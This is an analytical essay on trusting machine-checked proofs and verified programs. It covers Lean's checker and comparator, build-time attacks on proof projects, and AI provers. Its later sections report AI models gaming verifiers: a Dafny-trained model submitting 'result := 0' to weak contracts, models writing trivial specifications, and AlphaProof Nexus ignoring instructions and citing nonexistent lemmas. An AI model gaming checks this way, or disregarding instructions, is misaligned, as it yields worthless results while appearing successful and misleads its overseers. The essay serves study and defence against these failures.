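Code that proves a paper's main theorem may prove it in a different way from the paper. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had verified the claim, but the argument they had given ChatGPT was still wrong.

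They found milder differences of this kind between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function, up to order m, in terms of the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is slightly weaker than the printed lemma. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, but the Lean version makes the terms shrink faster, which requires one more derivative. Where the paper estimates an effect of the pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method that doesn't need a result the paper cites from the literature.

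These examples concern whether the Lean proof matches the written proof. They do not show that the Lean theorem is false, or even that the written proof contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Formalizers often change an argument to make it easier to check, and a proof that requires five derivatives where the paper requires four is still valid if the rest of it works with five.

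Someone who wants to know whether the equations can blow up under an outside force can rely on the Lean theorem if its statement is faithful. Someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse parts of it has less assurance, because written proofs in OpenAI's release can be wrong. Three papers that came without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative estimate in Lemma 8.6 should therefore read the printed argument as critically as any other, or get a Lean proof of that exact estimate.

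## The software around the checker

People rarely see a kernel's output directly. They see a check mark in an editor, a status on a website or a sentence in an announcement, all of which depend on other software to relay that output. Even if the statement is faithful and the kernel is sound, a fault in that software can lead someone to announce a result that no kernel has checked.

### From source file to announcement

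When a stranger sends you a Lean project that is said to prove a theorem, Lean has to interpret the text before it can check the proof, and imported files can affect how it does so. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an accidental example. One of the Claude agents that wrote the Fermat proof used two parts of Mathlib that each define something called `Gamma`, one a function and the other a group of matrices, and Lean rejected the file because the name was ambiguous. A hostile import can change a symbol's meaning without causing any error.

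The build then turns the source into finished definitions and proofs. It also runs any programs the author put in the files, including tactics, and these can do anything on your computer that you can. According to the Lean Language Reference, a determined attacker's library can take over the machine during the build, after which no check run on that machine can be trusted. Buzzard put the Fermat project in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

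Lean saves the result of a build in compiled files to avoid repeating the work. A program that runs during the build can write a theorem into these files without the kernel checking it. Because Lean loads the files straight into memory, a malformed file can also attack the program that opens it. People often download compiled copies of a large library instead of building it, so they must trust whoever made the copies not to have changed a definition.

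Independent kernels such as nanoda check a copy of the definitions and proofs exported in a simpler format. If the exporter wrote the wrong statement, the kernel would check that statement and report success. Lean also has a debugging option that skips the kernel entirely.

The last step is reporting the result. The Claude agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that divides a large proof into thousands of separate theorems. To save time, it compiles each proof against only the statements of the theorems that the proof uses. On August 17, 2026, it marked Fermat's Last Theorem "Proved", although nobody had yet compiled the whole proof together.

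Checking theorems one at a time can miss circular reasoning. If two theorems were each used in the other's proof, both proofs would pass, but neither theorem would be established. Anthropic's recheck therefore had to confirm that the dependencies contained no circles, and that each proof matched the statement on the platform. When a team member asked whether the theorem was now formalized, an agent replied that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

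### Four levels of assurance

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks depending on whether a proof is honest or malicious. A proof is honest if its author is trying to produce a valid one, even if it contains mistakes or its tactics have bugs. A malicious proof is meant to mislead the reader or exploit a fault in the system. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

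That seems the right default, even though Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked. A reader who hasn't looked at the code can't tell which kind of proof it is, and the stricter checks add little burden for a project of ordinary size. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference listed proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards as situations that call for the strictest check, and the current edition adds unaligned AI.

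| Check | What it adds protection against | What it assumes about the project |
|---|---|---|
| Editor marks | An unfinished proof of this theorem, honest bugs in tactics | Imported libraries are honest and declare no unsound axioms |
| Axiom listing | Unfinished proofs and custom axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | The libraries' authors are honest |
| Rechecking stored proofs | Theorems that bypassed the kernel, faults in Lean's record of what it has checked | The stored files are well-formed, and the build did not compromise the machine |
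| Comparator with several kernels | Actively malicious proofs, bugs that only some of the kernels have | The trusted statement and everything it imports are right, and the sandbox holds |

All four checks also assume that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means.

The editor marks are enough for a mathematician writing a proof in good faith. The axiom listing covers everything the theorem depends on, but it can't detect a theorem that a hostile program inserted without a kernel check, because such a theorem need not use any axiom.

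The third check catches this by using a tool called lean4checker to read the stored proofs and send them through the kernel again. The tool can also recheck the imported libraries, or accept some of them unchecked to save time. The manual recommends running it automatically whenever a project changes, partly to deter simple attacks. But it doesn't validate the format of the stored files, and an attacker may also have changed how Lean interprets the theorem's statement. According to the manual, the check is meaningful only if the libraries' authors are not "very cunningly malicious".

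### How the comparator works

Someone who wants a proof first writes a challenge, a Lean file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof. Someone else submits a solution, which contains the same theorem with a proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, which documents an earlier, separate version of the tool, describes what happens next.

1. The comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result.
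2. It does the same with the solution. The submitted code can run at this stage, but the sandbox lets it write to little besides the project's build folder.
3. It compares the two exports. The theorem's statement must be identical in both, and so must every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, normally Lean's standard three.
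5. It runs the whole exported solution through the kernel from the beginning. In the strictest mode of the current version, several independently written kernels must all accept it.

The submitted code runs only in the second step. After that, the comparator works with exported data, which cannot run anything, so a program hidden in the solution cannot interfere. A solution that redefines the natural numbers fails at the third step because the definitions differ.

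The user must also make sure that everything the challenge imports is trustworthy, and must not run the tool from an account with special privileges. The user must not have built the solution beforehand either, because its code could have altered the challenge. This rule is easy to break by accident, since opening a Lean file in an editor normally runs its code.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to supply. A challenge might ask for a number `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`, and 38 would be a good answer. But another challenge might ask for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting the answer "true" or "false". A solver could submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. The comparator would accept this, so Reservoir tells users to have a person or another program review every solution of this kind. Adamczewski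 and Bloom avoided the difficulty in FrontierMath Erdős by replacing the open question about colouring the plane with three definite conjectures.

The manual lists what a user still has to assume after the comparator has accepted a proof:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- The comparator handles the files correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all the kernels at once.
- The trusted statement contains no human error and is not misleading.
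- The user has met all the requirements for running the tool.

The assumption about kernels should be that no combination of bugs lets the same false proof through every kernel, since two unrelated bugs let the false Collatz proof past two kernels. The assumption about the sandbox matters too. According to the earlier documentation, users should run the comparator inside a further layer of protection because the sandbox has a known weakness, which a later version of Linux was due to fix.

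These tools protect only people who use them. In December 2025, when Comparator was at best a beta version, Rute urged Lean users to try it (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). It has since become a standard Lean command, and public benchmarks rely on it. In the benchmark that Reservoir's *lean eval* describes, solutions may import certain outside libraries, but problem statements may not. This is sensible because a faulty definition in one of those libraries can make a proof harder or easier to find but can't change what must be proved.

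Some people who work on secure software expect a failure anyway. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a wager that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a seemingly significant result will pass the comparator and take experts at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw can be a bug in Lean, a risk the comparator was built to reduce, or a subtly wrong statement, the risk it can do least about.

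### Proofs too large for an ordinary computer

Anyone can in principle rerun these checks, but a big enough proof makes this difficult. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's creators, counted 60,475 Lean files in Anthropic's Fermat proof, on top of 8,312 in Mathlib. When Buzzard tried to compile the project, he quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the project compiled there and passed the comparator. It took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib. Anthropic says a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine of about this size.

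An important outside check of Anthropic's proof ran on a computer that Anthropic had provided. This is less worrying because the code is public and cloud companies rent out similar machines by the hour, so a sceptic can repeat the check without Anthropic's help. But far fewer people will do so than would compile a proof that fits on a laptop, and everyone else has to rely on the reports of those who do.

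Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports checks that went well beyond the platform's "Proved" mark. The team first recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. The next day it built them as a single project, set up so that the build would fail if the final theorem used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents proved. The team then ran the comparator with a reference file that imports only Mathlib, so none of the 13 million lines can affect the meaning of the trusted statement.

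Nanoda accepted every declaration, but the proof was so large that the team first had to modify the checker to run faster. According to Anthropic, the modifications are small and public, and they leave the rules of the logic unchanged. They still add to the trusted computing base, so a sceptic who wants to rely on this second check has to read them or find a machine that can run the original.

Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged roughly 100 lines, which he inspected and found to define a convenient tactic. This is useful evidence because the kernel bugs of 2026 mostly required an attacker to write programs that run inside Lean. But the agent may have missed something, which is a good reason to run the comparator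 as well.

A verdict on such a proof also goes out of date. These checks date from August and early September, before Lean's developers fixed the three soundness bugs reported by Selsam. Rechecking the exported proof with newer kernels would address this. Moving the source to a newer version of Lean is harder. An upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. Unless someone keeps updating the source, future readers will need the old software to rebuild the proof from it.

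### What a verified program relies on

Even after a kernel has accepted a theorem about a program, the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and any unverified code running alongside it can make the program behave differently from the one in the theorem.

seL4, the operating-system core that Paulson cites against the critics of verification, comes with an unusually clear account of this. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that the proofs take for granted. One is about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, with a similar amount on others. Another is about 1,200 lines of boot code, because the proof begins once the system is already in memory and in a proper initial state. The hardware must work as specified, and the assembly code must manage the processor's caches correctly.

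Some hardware, including many network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A misbehaving device could therefore overwrite the operating system's kernel, so its driver needs its own proof. The proof that secrets don't leak covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing, so an attacker might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes.

Virtual memory keeps programs out of each other's data. The developers verified this protection, but the same mechanism can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. They identified the conditions under which it does no harm and proved that the kernel meets them. The proof does not guarantee that this list of conditions is complete, and the developers openly ask readers to trust them on this.

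For some processors, the compiler no longer has to be trusted. seL4 has a proof that connects the C code to the machine code on ARM and 64-bit RISC-V, so a compiler bug that changed the program's behaviour would make that proof fail. The proof relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL. This is probably still better than trusting the compiler, because the solvers only have to be right about this one program, whereas the compiler's output would go unchecked. The developers advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about the listed assumptions instead, because these are much more likely to cause trouble.

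When programmers write code in an ordinary language and verify it in Lean, they must also trust the tool that translates it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes the verification of cryptographic code written in Rust. Extraction tools translate the Rust code into Lean, and AI systems then prove theorems about the translation. The kernel checks all the proofs, but the theorems are about the Lean version. If the extraction tool mistranslated a line, the theorems might not hold for the Rust code that people run.

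Faults of this kind turned up in April 2026 around lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Kiran Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent attack it. The agent used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it fail.

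*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports that the agent found no memory faults in the verified code after more than 105 million runs, but did find two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, where a miscalculated size could make a program write past the end of its allocated memory. Every version of Lean had this fault, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the fix. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It didn't check the size an archive listed for its contents, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

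The theorem about compressing and decompressing would not have ruled out the second fault in any case, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, not an attacker's archive. A verified archive reader would need a theorem about every possible file, including malformed ones.

The string-function fault that Trail of Bits found in September was a bigger problem for verified programs than for mathematical proofs. For certain inputs, the function's definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Someone could have correctly proved that a program built on this function returns an empty string, and the program would still have returned something else when run. The fault did little damage to mathematics, because a proof was at risk only if it used the result of compiled code, which the axiom listing shows. Verified programs have no such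 warning, because every program that runs uses compiled code. Trail of Bits found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours but took five days to make the compiled function match its definition.

Researchers saw this pattern long before AI systems wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. The researchers then built a toolkit for testing that boundary, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Like the CompCert study,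 these results fit the share claim but don't support the absolute one.

AI may also make it easier to reduce the amount of software that must be trusted. Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, had AI agents write a very fast program for FizzBuzz, a children's counting game, in assembly language. A single Lean theorem covers every byte that the program prints, on up to 64 threads. The agents verified the 1,053 lines of assembly directly, so the theorem doesn't depend on a compiler or on Lean's runtime. It still depends on a formal description of what the processor's instructions do, and on the operating system that passes the output along.

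## Whether optimization concentrates on gaps in the specification

An honest author rarely runs into most of the faults described so far. AI systems that write proofs and verified programs are in a different position, because their developers often train them by rewarding any answer that a verifier accepts. Every fault that gets a bad answer accepted is then a possible way to earn the reward. This suggests an argument that better checkers push AI systems towards specification gaps, the differences between what a specification demands and what its author wanted:

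1. Training or search rewards a system for acceptance.
2. The system can get an answer accepted by solving the problem, or by exploiting a fault in the checker, a fault in the surrounding software or a specification gap.
3. Optimization favours the cheapest route it finds.
4. Hardening the checker and its software makes their faults more expensive to exploit but leaves gaps as cheap as before.

As checkers improve, a larger share of successful attempts are specification hacking, which means passing the verifier by exploiting a gap in the specification instead of doing the intended task.

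Removing other faults raises the share of false successes that come from gaps in the specification, even if systems exploit no more gaps than before. The worrying claim is that systems exploit more gaps than they would have if the checker had stayed weak.

### Who writes the statement

Whether optimization concentrates on gaps in the specification depends a lot on who controls the formal statement. If people write it, audit it carefully and use a tool like the comparator to check that the system proved that exact statement, a gap exists only if those people made a mistake. If they made none, a system that can neither solve the problem nor break the software can't pass the check.

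If the system writes the specification as well as the program, it can always choose a postcondition that every program satisfies, such as Dafny's `ensures true`. It can therefore leave a gap in the specification on every task with almost no effort, however reliable the checker is.

The premise that acceptance earns the reward also holds to different degrees. Developers who train a model on a verifier's verdicts change the model, and it may learn to look for gaps. People who run a finished prover until the checker accepts something don't change the prover, but they still keep only the accepted answers. Developers can also reward things besides acceptance, which makes a big difference.

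### A model trained on Dafny's verdicts

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, describes a model that learned specification hacking during training. Tan started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and a set of programming exercises translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for testing. Each exercise had an English description, a formal contract and an empty method body for the model to fill in.

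An answer earned a reward of 1 if it built and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The partial credit gave the model something to learn from at the start of training, when hardly any of its answers verified.

Tan had anticipated some ways of cheating. A script compared the contract in each answer with the original and gave no reward if the model had changed a precondition or postcondition, which in effect fixed the specification. The script also rejected commands that tell Dafny to skip part of the verification, such as `assume false`.

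The mean reward on the test exercises rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539. The thesis reports this as a rise in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, which is easy to mistake for a pass rate. Answers that built but did not verify also earned some reward, so the pass rate at the peak must have been between 53.4% and 58.1%, still a large improvement for a model whose answers almost never verified before.

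Tan then looked at the answers to five test exercises that the system had logged throughout training. The ones that verified were often very short. In an exercise called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result not be negative:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's whole program was `result := 0;`. Dafny correctly accepted it, because 0 is not negative, but the program doesn't solve the exercise.

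Another exercise asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function defined by a formula in the same file, and the model simply called that function. Tan calls this specification leakage, because the contract gives away the solution. Unlike the cowbell program, this program gives the right answer, so it is a failure only if the goal was for the model to learn to program.

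Tan's script would not have flagged either program. The thesis defines the hack rate as the share of verified answers that changed the contract or used a forbidden command. Both programs were verified and did neither, so by that measure they were legitimate successes.

### Why training finds the gaps first

Tan used a training method called GRPO, which has the model answer the same exercise several times and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that exercise. Suppose rewards are all or nothing and each of K answers succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

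1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Tan used eight answers per exercise. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at a hard exercise with a faithful contract, a group of eight answers is useful for training only 0.8% of the time. If another exercise has a gap that the model hits once in 10 attempts, the figure is 57%, about 70 times as high. The model therefore learns mostly from the gap early in training, without any plan to cheat.

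The "cheapest route" in the argument is therefore the one the model is most likely to find by chance. That helps explain why a small model would learn to return 0 long before it found a bug in Dafny or its solver. Tan's run called the verifier about 200,000 times, and the logged answers Tan describes exploited contracts, leaked helper functions and the partial credit, with no sign of a solver bug.

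This is good evidence that training on a verifier's verdicts can teach specification hacking, but we can't determine from five exercises how much of the 58% came from such hacking. We also can't tell whether the anti-cheating script pushed the model towards gaps, because Tan did not train a second model without it. The model might have exploited the same weak contracts without the script.

### Training on better specifications

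Tan next tried to remove the bad exercises. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and Tan kept 1,149. Of the 677 tasks from the same source as the original exercises, Tan kept only 196. Some of the other 71% may have had no gaps, since Tan also dropped tasks that were too easy.

The same kind of training did much worse on the filtered tasks. The mean reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. Filtering made the reward more accurate but much rarer, so the model had less to learn from. Some of the difference between filtered and unfiltered tasks must come from the removal of gaps and some from harder tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

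The thesis's other headline result is a rise from 9.7% to 31.1% on these filtered tasks. The 9.7% is the final mean reward of the 7-billion-parameter model, which had one attempt at each task. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a different, 30-billion-parameter model verified within four attempts, using Dafny's error messages after each failure. Tan points out that the model, the number of attempts, the reward and the training software all changed between the two results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

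The larger model's improvement, from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end, is a fairer measure of what training achieved. The extra attempts contributed little. In 320 logged test runs, the model verified 90 programs, 87 of them on the first attempt. After a failure, it often submitted an empty or nearly empty program.

At least some of this progress was real. In one training run, the model repaired a program for finding the largest element of an array by working out a stronger loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats. Some of the filtered tasks probably still have gaps, because Tan tolerated a little leakage and relied on another model's judgment to find the rest. But the result suggests that training on verdicts can teach a model to write verified programs when most of the specifications are decent.

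Tan concludes that developers who use a verifier still have to design a reward, but they do so by writing the specifications. That seems right, and it means that anyone collecting training tasks for a verifier should treat a weak contract as a bug in the reward.

### Models that write their own specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave their models the opposite task, which was to add a specification to a Dafny program that lacked one. At first, they rewarded a model when its output compiled and Dafny could verify the program against the new specification.

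The models learned to write specifications that were easy to verify. For example, one program searches a square grid for a cell marked "p". The reference specification, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, requires the program to return the position of such a cell. The trained model's version requires only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the grid's width. Other specifications contained padding such as `"abc" == "abc"`.

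Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for writing a specification at least as strong as the reference, meaning that it allowed every input the reference allowed and guaranteed at least as much about the output. Dafny can check this automatically because both specifications are formal. The table shows the results for their 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Dafny verifies the program | Specification at least as strong as the reference |
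|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| Plus reward for acceptance | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| Plus reward for acceptance and strength | 75.0% | 44.7% |

Rewarding acceptance raised the verification rate by 37 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 4, so almost all of the additional approvals were for weaker specifications. The difference was larger for the smallest model, whose verification rate rose from 33.6% to 92.8% while its share of strong specifications rose from 18.0% to 20.7%.

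This supports the concentration argument well for systems that write their own specifications. A better checker would not have helped, because Dafny correctly accepted that the coordinates are at least −1.

Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures in detail. In 60 the specification was too weak, in 51 Dafny could not verify it, and in four it was trivial, such as `ensures true`. They conclude that the model's main problem is writing strong specifications, and that outright cheating is rare.

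That is a fair description of the model they examined, but that model had already been trained with the reward for strength. A trivial specification fails the comparison with the reference, so it no longer earned the full reward. The four trivial cases show that the obvious exploit had mostly disappeared under that reward, but they are little evidence of what a model does when it is rewarded only for acceptance.

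The 60 weak specifications are harder to interpret. In one, a program that processes weather data needed conditions on every measurement, but the model limited the values of only two. The model may have learned to do this when it was rewarded for acceptance, or it may have been unable to do better. Some specifications were also counted as weak because the comparison failed to parse, so 60 may be too high.

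Yan and colleagues' remedy relied on a reference that the model could not change, which moved part of the way from a specification the system writes itself to a fixed one. The model can still exploit any weaknesses in the reference, and here the reference came from another AI model.

### Selection without any intent to cheat

Gaps in the specification can account for much of a prover's output even if the prover has learned nothing about them. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 formal problems in a collection are misstated. The prover can prove 80% of the misstated problems, because the mistakes made them easy, but only 2% of the 970 faithful ones, because those are hard research questions. It then proves 24 misstated problems and about 19 faithful ones, so about 55% of its accepted proofs are of the wrong statement, even though only 3% of the problems were misstated.

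The prover in this example spends the same effort on every problem and has no information about which ones are misstated. The same thing happens when doctors screen for a rare disease with a test that is usually right, and most positive results are false alarms.

If m is the share of misstated problems, q the chance of proving one of them, and s the chance of proving a faithful problem, then the share of accepted proofs that concern the wrong statement is

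mq / (mq + (1 − m)s).

| Prover | Misstated problems proved | Faithful problems proved | Share about the wrong statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves 2% of the faithful problems | 24 | 19 | 55% |
| Proves 50% of the faithful problems | 24 | 485 | 5% |

The formula assumes a perfect checker. The share depends on how hard the faithful problems are for the prover. A better prover reduces it from 55% to 5% without anyone correcting the statements. But people tend to give better provers harder problems, which lowers s and raises the share again.

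This also suggests that an expert's time is better spent checking statements after the prover has proved them than before. Halving the number of misstated problems in advance would require reading many statements, and would reduce the share of proved statements that are misstated only from 55% to 38%. Reading just the 43 or so proved statements could catch all 24 misstated ones.

### What Google DeepMind found

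*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Erdős problems that resembles this example. Its agent, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, writes Lean proofs and revises them using Lean's error messages. The agent could edit only marked parts of each file, and a validator checked that it had not changed the problem improperly. It succeeded on nine of 353 problems (2.5%), and after each success experts checked that the statement was faithful.

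The ambiguity over "density" in Problem 741 also affected Problem 125, and the agent first solved both for exact density. After people reworded the problems, it solved the new versions too. Counting the first attempts, at least two of the eleven or more accepted proofs addressed a reading that people later replaced. Two of eleven is about 18%, in a collection that experts had reviewed. The share would be higher by Adamczewski and Bloom's stricter count of four clear solutions.

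Something similar happened with a problem about whether two families of functions are the same, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent settled the question for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent then settled that version too, with help from numerical experiments.

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri and colleagues, 2026) gives better counts for the whole collection. In late 2026 the collection contained 7,559 statements, and its contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations, equal to about 4% of that number. The true rate must have been higher, since nobody has found them all. But the 291 include statements that were too strong or simply different from what was intended, and a prover can't exploit all of those.

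Firsching and colleagues regularly run AI provers over the collection and report that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations". They give no figure, but the calculation predicts this result for a collection full of open problems.

They also audited 100 easier statements, half of them research problems with known solutions and the rest mostly textbook results and sanity checks. Of the 14 that were unfaithful, seven differed slightly from the originals but were no easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The best AI system in their tests proved 68 of the 100, so the three weak statements could make up at most 4.4% of its successes, close to the 5% in the example with the stronger prover.

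These two findings come from different problems, so they are not a controlled experiment. Still, the same collection seems to have produced mostly false successes when the problems were very hard, and few false ones when a prover could solve most of the problems.

Most of these mistakes would have been harmless if the statements containing them had stayed unproved, and some were harmless even after the statements were proved. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 at first included an unintended hypothesis that could have made the problem easier, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. A prover can therefore leave a gap unused when a proof that doesn't rely on it is just as easy to find.

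An earlier Google DeepMind search, which used ordinary language instead of Lean, had a much lower yield. Of 200 candidate solutions that people graded, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about a system that formalizes research papers. The search had started with 700 problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the AI had found some of the 13 answers in the literature. *LeanMarathon* presents a complete Lean proof as the way to close the gap between candidates and meaningful solutions. Requiring one would eliminate candidates with faulty arguments, but a correct answer to an unintended question would still pass.

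### Checkers are a target too

The argument assumes that faults in a hardened checker are difficult to exploit. The kernel bugs that AI systems found in 2026 cast some doubt on this assumption, because they show that AI search is good at finding more than specification gaps.

In most of these searches, though, people had asked for checker bugs, with a proof of `False` as the goal. The searches show what a capable model can find when asked to look for such bugs, but not how it would behave if it were simply rewarded for accepted proofs. Kumar's false proof of the Collatz result is more troubling because its stated target was a theorem, but it is a single case.

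A checker bug is worth much more than a gap in one problem's specification because it works on every problem, including those stated correctly. Suppose finding a usable kernel bug costs $50,000 of computing and finding a gap in a badly stated problem costs $100. The gap is cheaper for a single problem, but over 10,000 problems the bug costs only $5 each. A large training run can include enough problems to make a checker exploit worthwhile, so it would be a mistake to neglect the checker on the assumption that AI systems will exploit the specification instead.

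Fixing a bug in a proof checker's kernel protects every theorem it checks, whereas fixing a gap in one specification leaves the others unchanged, and people write new specifications every day. Stronger AI search could therefore make well-maintained kernels steadily more reliable over time, as maintainers fix the bugs it finds, while the number of specification gaps keeps growing. This seems a better reason to expect optimization to concentrate on those gaps than the idea that they are always easier to find.

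### What happens when a checker improves

Suppose the prover in the example of the 1,000 problems has found a proof of `False`. It can get all 1,000 statements accepted and does not need gaps in the specification. Once the developers fix the bug that allowed this proof, the prover can prove only 24 misstated problems and 19 faithful ones.

The number of proofs that exploit a gap rose from 0 to 24 when the checker improved. The absolute claim is true in this narrow sense, because one of the other risks grew. But the number of worthless proofs fell from 1,000 to 24, and the prover now gets nothing accepted on the remaining 957 problems.

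When DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus could not solve a problem, it often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. It kept doing this after Tsoukalas and colleagues told it to stop. It also relied on lemmas that it described as known results but that did not exist. None of these shortcuts led to a false success, because Lean marks a proof with an unproved lemma as unfinished.

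If the prover may write its own statements, however, it can replace each of the 1,000 problems with something trivial after the bug is fixed and have all of them accepted again. The proofs are still worthless, but now because the statements are trivial. The results in *Re:Form* suggest that training can produce this behaviour quite easily if acceptance is the only reward.

In many real projects, the statement is nominally fixed but can still change under pressure to get a proof accepted. An AI system may translate a theorem and then revise the translation until it finds a proof, or a programmer may let a coding agent loosen a contract that Dafny keeps rejecting. Whether an AI wrote the statement matters less than whether the statement can change during the search for a proof. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 18 statements AI systems formalized for its Erdős benchmark may contain errors. But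 the statements were settled before any solver was scored on them, so any errors should be ordinary mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to make the problems easier more often than harder.

The concentration argument therefore holds only under certain conditions. If a system can influence the specification and is rewarded only for acceptance, weak specifications are likely, however good the checker is. If people fix the specifications in advance, results that exploit gaps will be overrepresented among those accepted whenever the intended problems are hard for the system. Selection alone causes this, even if the system never learns to look for gaps. A single statement that is fixed and faithful has no gap to exploit, so improving the checker can only help.

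Neither Tan nor Yan and colleagues tested the stronger claim that a better checker makes a system more inclined to look for gaps in the specification. A fairly simple direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same mixture of faithful and faulty specifications, one with a checker that has a known, easily exploited bug and the other with that bug repaired. Researchers could then give both copies new tasks with the repaired checker and compare how often each exploited a gap.

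## How specifications can be tested

Yan and colleagues got stronger specifications from their models by comparing each one with a reference. Most specifications have no reference, so researchers have looked for other ways to find faults in them before anyone relies on a proof.

### Two programs that satisfy the same specification

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, ask whether a specification settles what a program must return. They call it strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input. Write Q(x, y) for "the specification accepts output y for input x". In a strong specification, for every valid x,

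Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) imply y₁ = y₂.

To show that a specification is weak, you only need two programs that satisfy it and one valid input on which they return different outputs. For example, one Dafny program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification requires only that the result not be negative. The DafnyCert tool replaced the whole program with `result := 0`, and Dafny verified the replacement too. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

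The two programs and the input form a certificate. Anyone can verify both programs, run them and see that the outputs differ, without trusting whoever found them. DafnyCert searches for such pairs by making small changes to the original program, such as adding 1 to an expression or swapping two elements of a list. It keeps the versions that Dafny still verifies and runs them on random valid inputs.

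To show that a specification is strong, the tool generates a short program that calls the original twice on the same input, then runs Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. The proof can use only what the contract guarantees about each call, not the fact that both calls run the same code. If the proof succeeds, the contract alone must determine the result.

*VeriEquivBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written Dafny code, introduced an earlier check of this kind to score specifications without a human-written reference. Dafny tries to prove that any output satisfying the contract is the same as the one the program returns. If it succeeds, the specification is strong. A failure is inconclusive, because Dafny may have missed a proof that exists. When Silva and colleagues ran this check on their own data and counted every failure as a weak specification, 108 of the 3,195 specifications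 that failed turned out to be strong.

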